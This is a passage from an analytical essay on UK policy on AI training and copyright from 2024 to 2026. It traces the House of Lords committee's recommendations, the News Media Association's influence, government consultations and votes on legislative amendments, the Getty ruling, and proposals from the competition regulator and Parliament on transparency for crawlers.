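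The last recommendation dealt with secrecy, which publishers had described as the main obstacle to enforcing their rights. The committee had received several detailed proposals. The British Copyright Council wanted the IPO to have powers to oversee and enforce copyright in AI models, and RELX wanted developers to keep records that rightsholders could consult. Google DeepMind said such schemes would be technically "challenging". The committee asked for "a mechanism" without describing it.

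More importantly, it placed this mechanism in a voluntary code. A developer that had used pirated books or ignored publishers' signals would have had good reason not to sign. The committee recognised this weakness in its chapter on regulation, which said it was "naïve" to think voluntary agreements would be enough to keep powerful models safe and recommended mandatory tests. On copyright, the committee relied on the threat of legislation if the talks failed, so the value of the fifth recommendation depended heavily on whether the government took the deadline seriously.

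None of the report's recommendations dealt with models trained abroad, although the committee quoted Camrose raising the problem. The NMA had wanted a rule for every developer trading in the UK. Without one, a company could follow the committee's advice in Britain and do its copying elsewhere.

### Did the NMA influence the text?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee quoted the *Financial Times*, DMG Media and Guardian Media Group in its chapter on copyright, but it did not cite the NMA in any chapter. The reference number of the NMA's submission, LLM0029, appears only once, in the report's list of witnesses.

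The footnotes are an imperfect record of the evidence the committee used. One gives Publishers' Licensing Services the number LLM0028, which belongs to another witness, and another gives two music organisations the same number. But a wrong number cannot explain the NMA's absence, because its name does not appear in the footnotes either. One footnote lists 17 submissions from critics of unlicensed training, including those of Getty Images and the Association of Illustrators, but not the NMA's. The list also omits Warner Music Group and the Professional Publishers Association, which both sent evidence.

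No finding or recommendation in the report can be traced to the NMA. The committee may still have read the NMA's evidence without citing it. There were over 900 pages to review, and when several witnesses make the same point, an author will often cite only one or two.

One recommendation can be traced to a news publisher. The committee described DMG Media's difficulty in telling search crawlers from AI crawlers, and in the next paragraph recommended that developers declare what their crawlers are for. It gave the same reason as DMG, that large firms might exploit their dominance in one market to gain an advantage in another. DMG's *Daily Mail* is an NMA title, so the NMA's members had some influence even if the association had none.

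The committee had other reasons to favour rightsholders. It had criticised the IPO's plans in January 2023, months before the NMA wrote to it. InPublishing's *NUJ welcomes House of Lords report* records that the National Union of Journalists had also raised the unlawful scraping of journalism in its evidence, and the committee cited the union elsewhere in the report, on regulation. One member, Baroness Wheatcroft, declared that she chaired the *Financial Times* appointments and oversight committee. She may have known publishers' concerns first-hand, though nothing in the report suggests that her role affected the text. The NMA most likely strengthened a case that many others were already making, and the committee would probably have reached the same conclusions without the NMA's evidence.

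### Reactions to the report

The NMA welcomed the report on the day it came out. InPublishing's *NMA responds to report* reproduces a statement in which Owen Meredith said it was "right that this report reflects growing concerns" about the use of copyrighted material without consent. He said that nobody should use publishers' journalism without "transparency, consent, and fair remuneration", and that journalism would be vital against the dangers of generative AI in a year of elections across the world. He did not mention the NMA's evidence or claim credit for the findings.

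Meredith described the first recommendation in terms that suited publishers. He hoped the government would follow the committee by "making clear the applicability of copyright law", wording that implies the law applies. The committee had asked a more open question, whether the law gave enough protection. He also called the copyright regime "robust", although the committee had just said it was failing. He did not comment on the committee's neutrality between opt-in and opt-out, or on its decision to leave transparency to a voluntary code.

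techUK, the technology industry's trade body, published a summary for its members the same day, *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, which listed copyright among the report's main topics. Developers had already argued against compulsory licensing in their evidence. The committee answered their claim that AI's benefits justified unlicensed use, but its answer to their warning that they could train elsewhere was much weaker.

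Camrose, whose evidence the committee had criticised, praised the report as a whole after he left office. In a Lords debate on 21 November 2024 he called it "compelling, balanced and, in my opinion, excellent", according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2024). By then, Baroness Stowell had described his former department's work on copyright as "inadequate and deteriorating", in a letter quoted in UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*.

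## What the government did about the recommendations, 2024 to 2026

### The end of the code

The government gave up on the IPO code four days after the committee published its report. On 6 February 2024, its response to the AI White Paper consultation confirmed that the working group had failed to reach agreement, as the Copyright Agency's *UK working group unable to agree AI copyright code* (2024) records. Mishcon de Reya's *Government confirms failure to reach agreement on copyright or AI code* describes the failure as unsurprising, given how far apart the two sides were. Two of the committee's five recommendations had told the IPO what the abandoned code should do, including give rightsholders a way to check training data.

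The NMA reacted mildly. In *NMA Responds To Government Response To AI Consultation*, Owen Meredith welcomed the government's promise to look for ways to get "greater transparency from AI developers" and did not mention the failed talks.

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, formally responded to the committee in a document dated 17 April and published on 2 May. Donelan (2024) answered all the committee's findings and recommendations on copyright in one passage. She repeated the general rule that Viscount Camrose had given the committee, and added that its application to AI models was disputed. She would not say more because the courts were hearing cases that "must be allowed to conclude independently". On payment, she pointed to licensing deals that companies were already making.

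Donelan agreed with the committee most on transparency. She accepted that developers should disclose more about their training data, and said the government was separately asking for views on the purposes of crawlers, but she first wanted to establish what was technically feasible and proportionate. She offered no options for legislation, although the committee had asked for them if the talks had not succeeded by spring. Her passage on copyright did not mention public procurement.

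Baroness Stowell replied on the day the response came out, calling the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" and its argument about court cases "misguided and unconvincing" (Stowell, 2024). She accepted that ministers should not interpret the law or comment on a case, but said they could announce that they meant to remove the uncertainty. This is a good answer, because Parliament can change the law for the future without telling a judge how to decide an existing dispute.

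Stowell also compared the roughly £400 million she said had gone to the AI Safety Institute with a "failed series of roundtables" on copyright. Donelan's response gave spending on the institute as £100 million, so the gap may have been smaller than Stowell suggested, though still large.

Her letter went further than the committee's report, which had asked only for options. She wrote that copyright law "needs updating to ensure legal clarity". She said a few larger publishers might get licensing deals while smaller outlets lost out, a concern for an association with hundreds of local titles. She also said that the government's reluctance to act amounted to "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices". A spokesperson for Donelan's department told Computer Weekly that it was supporting artists and wanted them to work in partnership with AI companies (*Lords say government must ‘go beyond’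 current approach to LLMs*, 2024).

Donelan conceded a little in a second letter on 16 May, which UK Parliament published. She accepted that the copyright framework might need "legal clarification" and said she had agreed with her American counterpart to discuss transparency. Six days later the Prime Minister called a general election, which Labour won on 4 July.

### Labour's preference for an opt-out

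The Lords did not debate the report until 21 November 2024. Stowell told the House that she had "not been impressed with the new Government's approach so far either", according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Vallance answered for the government. As Sir Patrick Vallance, he had written the review that led to the IPO code, and Stowell pointed out that he had once advocated an opt-out for data mining. She did not reject the idea outright, but said that rightsholders must be able to check whether developers had respected a request to block crawlers, and that developers who broke the rules must face meaningful sanctions. At present, she said, a publisher's only option was to risk an expensive court case against a company with far greater legal resources.

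Vallance's reasons for caution were much the same as Donelan's. In the ministerial speeches reproduced by Parallel Parliament, he said that the application of copyright law to AI was disputed all over the world. Rightsholders wanted control, payment and transparency, while developers considered access to good material necessary for training leading models in the UK. He said it was "not straightforward" to satisfy both. He disliked describing them as two opposing camps, because many creative people use AI in their own work. He also agreed with Camrose, by then in opposition, that international co-operation was needed because training might move abroad. He promised a formal consultation but did not respond to Stowell's conditions for an opt-out.

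The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opened that consultation on 17 December and gave people ten weeks to reply. The creative industries minister, Chris Bryant, presented it as a response to both sides' complaints. Bryant (2024) said that rightsholders were finding it difficult to control the use of their work, and that developers were finding UK law difficult to navigate. There were four options:

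- leave the law as it was;
- require a licence in all cases;
- create a broad exception for data mining, with no opt-out;
- create an exception from which rightsholders could opt out, with transparency rules for developers.

Ministers preferred the last option. *UK consults on proposals to give creative industries and AI developers clarity*, a notice from the Society for Computers and Law, explains that the exception would cover commercial training, and that the government would do more work on opt-out standards and transparency before bringing it into force. The plan therefore went some way towards meeting Stowell's conditions, but the government was asking publishers to support an exception before anyone had designed its safeguards.

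They campaigned against it instead. On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, national and regional newspapers ran the same cover with the slogan "Make It Fair". Many in the creative industries already suspected that the government had made up its mind. Anna Ganley of the Society of Authors later told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that ministers had published their AI Opportunities Action Plan before the consultation closed, which seemed to point to "some predetermined outcomes".

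The government's progress statement of December 2025 reported that 88% of respondents to the online questionnaire wanted licences to be required in all cases, while only 3% chose the government's preferred option. The respondents had selected themselves, and creative organisations had urged people to take part, so the figures are better evidence of the campaign's strength than of public opinion. But they did show ministers that the preferred option, intended as a compromise, had hardly any support among the people it was supposed to reassure.

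### Baroness Kidron's amendments

While the consultation was open, the Lords were considering the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other uses of data. Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer, used it to bring copyright before Parliament. On 28 January 2025 the Lords voted by 145 to 126 to add her clauses, which would have required ministers to make regulations on four matters:

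- **Jurisdiction.** Operators of crawlers and general-purpose AI models with links to the UK would have to comply with UK copyright law wherever the copying took place.
- **Crawlers.** Operators would have to name each crawler, the company responsible for it and its purposes. They would need separate crawlers for search and for AI, and a site that blocked one for AI must not become harder to find in search.
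- **Training data.** Developers would have to disclose what they had scraped and used, in enough detail for copyright owners to find their own work.
- **Enforcement.** The Information Commissioner would make sure that companies complied.

The clauses covered most of what the NMA had asked for in March 2024. They also went well beyond the committee's 2024 report.

The government removed the amendments in the Commons in March. Ministers said they needed to consider the consultation responses before legislating, and that transparency had to be worked out together with licensing, access to data and technical standards. They also worried about the burden on smaller developers.

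In May, Kidron proposed a narrower amendment that dealt only with transparency. It would have required developers to tell copyright owners which works they had used and how they had obtained them. The Lords supported it by 272 to 125 on 12 May. The Commons rejected it on the formal ground that it would involve public spending. The Lords voted for further versions before giving way in June.

The government's argument about timing was reasonable in January, while the consultation was still open. It was weaker by May, because the consultation had closed and the government's own preferred option included transparency. Ministers could fairly say that the detail was difficult, since a list that satisfies a record company may be useless to a newspaper. But the amendment left that detail to regulations, which ministers would have written.

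The Act became law on 19 June 2025 without any duty on developers to disclose training data. On copyright, Kidron and her supporters had won only reporting deadlines for ministers, who had to publish a progress statement within six months and, within nine months, an economic assessment of the four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development.

### The NMA and the technology industry return to the committee

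The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened a new inquiry on AI and copyright in November 2025. Baroness Keeley had by then replaced Stowell as chair. Meredith appeared for the NMA at the first hearing, on 4 November, and told the committee that developers had scraped news without transparency, consent or reward, which was "fundamentally unfair and, in our view, illegal".

He did not want the law changed, because he thought the copyright regime was fit for purpose and that the main problem was how slowly owners could enforce it. He also accused the government of being "in some ways" complicit in creating uncertainty, which developers had exploited. This criticism of the consultation is plausible, because a company that expects Parliament to legalise its conduct has less reason to buy a licence in the meantime.

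Meredith's main proposal was a register of bots, backed by either a new or an existing regulator, so that publishers could see who owned each crawler and what it was for, and decide whether to block it. He also wanted to know what data developers were collecting, in enough detail to allow an audit. He said licences often already include a right of audit, so that the owner can check that the buyer uses the material only as agreed.

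A register would help only with crawlers that identify themselves honestly, and not with articles that developers already hold. Viscount Colville of Culross asked one of the hardest technical questions in the dispute, whether labels on original data could survive through to the end user. Meredith answered only, "My understanding is yes, in short."

He was more convincing about the market. Some NMA members could negotiate directly with large AI companies, but many local publishers could not. He argued that local reporting should still be valuable, because a town such as Maidenhead may have only one or two authoritative sources of news. He saw more scope for charging AI companies for retrieval than for training. Software could authorise a particular bot for a particular purpose and sell it a licence immediately, much as automated auctions sell advertising space.

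On 9 December, Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) gave the technology industry's side to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. He said that copyright was never meant to regulate learning, by people or by machines, but should apply when a model's output copies a work. He thought licences made sense for distinctive data that was not publicly available, but said that among billions of web pages the value of any single item was "in effect, zero".

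Colville asked whether developers were making copies to build their databases. Sinclair agreed, and said this was why "a text and data-mining exception is understood to be needed". He maintained that such copying was not "expressive" and that nobody was sharing the copies with the world. But if developers need an exception, the claim that training is simply learning does not settle whether the copying is lawful under the present Act. Lord Knight of Weymouth added that human learning is often not free either, since somebody has usually paid for the book or newspaper.

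Sinclair also cited a study, commissioned by the CCIA, which found that an exception would be worth 20% to 40% of expected AI investment in the UK, or about £1 billion to £2 billion a year. Keeley had to ask several times what the percentages referred to. Both this estimate and the creative industries' figures for their losses came from interested parties. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition supported an exception on the grounds that large publishers were signing deals with large AI companies for undisclosed sums that British start-ups could not match.

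Antony Walker of techUK still supported the government's original package of an exception, an opt-out and transparency. When Keeley told him that the government had moved on, he replied that he was there to give techUK's position. He called the transparency mechanism "essential". Meredith agreed with him in principle, but Walker wanted transparency as a condition of an exception that would make training lawful, while Meredith wanted it as a way to enforce the existing law.

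### The High Court rules on Getty Images

On the day Meredith gave evidence, the High Court decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. The rest of its main copyright claim was that the finished model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this, holding that the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures.

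The ruling supported what Stability had told the committee in 2023 about its models. It also made foreign training look safer, because a company could apparently copy works abroad and offer the resulting model in Britain without infringing UK copyright. Ali used the case to argue for allowing training in the UK. The NMA could instead use it to argue that UK law needed to cover models trained elsewhere.

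Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The appeal could settle only part of the dispute, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests. Getty had abandoned its training claim, so the appeal did not cover whether it is lawful to train a model in the UK on unlicensed newspaper articles.

### The committee chooses a side

The committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* on 6 March 2026, after hearing 21 witnesses, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026). Its 2024 report had been neutral between opt-in and opt-out, but it now wanted ministers to rule out a new exception for commercial data mining and to concentrate on "licensing, transparency and enforcement within the existing framework" (quoted in Pinsent Masons, 2026). It also recommended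 legal transparency obligations for developers, having left transparency to the IPO code in 2024.

The committee had also changed its view of the problem. In 2024 it said the legal framework was failing, and Stowell's letter then called for the law to be updated. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026) records the committee's new view that the framework was not outdated, and that the trouble came from widespread unlicensed use and limited transparency. Meredith had argued almost exactly this in November, as had other rightsholders at the same hearing, so the NMA cannot take sole credit for the change.

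The committee also doubted the industry's economic case. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse* (2026) reports the committee's warning that weakening copyright in ways that could undermine the creative industries would be a "poor bet".

### The government drops its preference

On 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed, the government published its report and economic assessment. It no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. Piracy Monitor's *UK Parliament de-recommends copyright protection exception for AI, policy work ongoing* (2026) quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, who cited the committee's report and said that it would "take time to get this right". The government responded to the committee separately on 15 May, largely repeating what it had said in March, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to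 House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026) summarises the main point, that ministers had no current plans to amend copyright legislation.

Keeley was pleased, saying in Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) that the opt-out would have been "unworkable" and unfair to individual rightsholders. But the committee had asked ministers to rule out an exception, and they had only stopped preferring one. The decision not to amend copyright law also did not create the legal duty of transparency that the committee wanted.

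*Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition to Parliament, called for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they had trained on. The government replied on 27 August that greater transparency could help rightsholders assert their rights, and that it would look at "best practice" as part of a review. Donelan had said something similar more than two years earlier.

The House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) is a letter dated 13 October from Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray. She asked which minister and department now led on AI and copyright after a reorganisation of government. She noted that ministers had yet to say what regulatory action they would take, and asked when they would publish the review that was to cover transparency and what they were doing to support collective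 licensing for smaller creators.

### Crawlers and the competition regulator

The 2024 recommendation on crawlers made more progress through competition law than through copyright. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allowed the CMA to set rules for how Google treats others. On 28 January 2026 it proposed that Google should let publishers keep their content out of AI answers in search, and stop it being used to train AI models for other products, while still appearing in ordinary search results.

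The CMA's proposal was aimed at the problem DMG Media had described in 2023, and it went further than the committee's recommendation, which had asked only for disclosure. But it relied on controls that Google would operate, not on the separate crawlers the NMA had requested. A publisher that blocks a separate crawler can check its own server records to see whether the crawler has come back. If one crawler collects pages for every purpose, the publisher has to trust what Google or the regulator says about how an article is used afterwards.

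The CMA's rules for Google search did not cover unidentified bots run by other companies, so the NMA turned to Parliament, working with the Conservative MP Damian Hinds on the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill. Tobitt (2026), in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*, reported its launch in June, after a similar attempt in New York state. The bill would require bots visiting UK websites to declare who operates them, how to contact the operator and why they want the content. This requirement revives part of Kidron's crawler clause and is close to the register Meredith had proposed.

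A backbench MP's bill rarely becomes law without government help. Before this bill's scheduled second reading on 16 October, the bosses of eight national newspapers, from *The Guardian* to *The Sun*, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. Tobitt (2026), in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*, quotes their complaint that the AI debate "fixates on distant, existential risks" while this harm was already happening. The committee had made a similar criticism of the government in 2024.

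In October 2026 Meta gave notice of new terms for Facebook and Instagram. Any publisher that stayed on either platform would give Meta broad rights, without negotiation, to scrape and reuse its content, including articles it had never posted there. Publishers had until 20 November to decide whether to leave. *Meta ‘holding publishers over a barrel’, says News Media Association chief* (Brooker, 2026) reported that the CMA had opened an investigation into whether the terms could unfairly harm news publishers. Theo Bamber, who had succeeded Meredith as the NMA's chief executive in April, called on the government to back the regulator publicly.

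Copyright law alone may do little against such terms, because a publisher that accepts them has arguably given the permission the law requires. DMG faced a similar choice with Google in 2023, except that a publisher that refused these terms would lose its audience on social media instead of its place in search.
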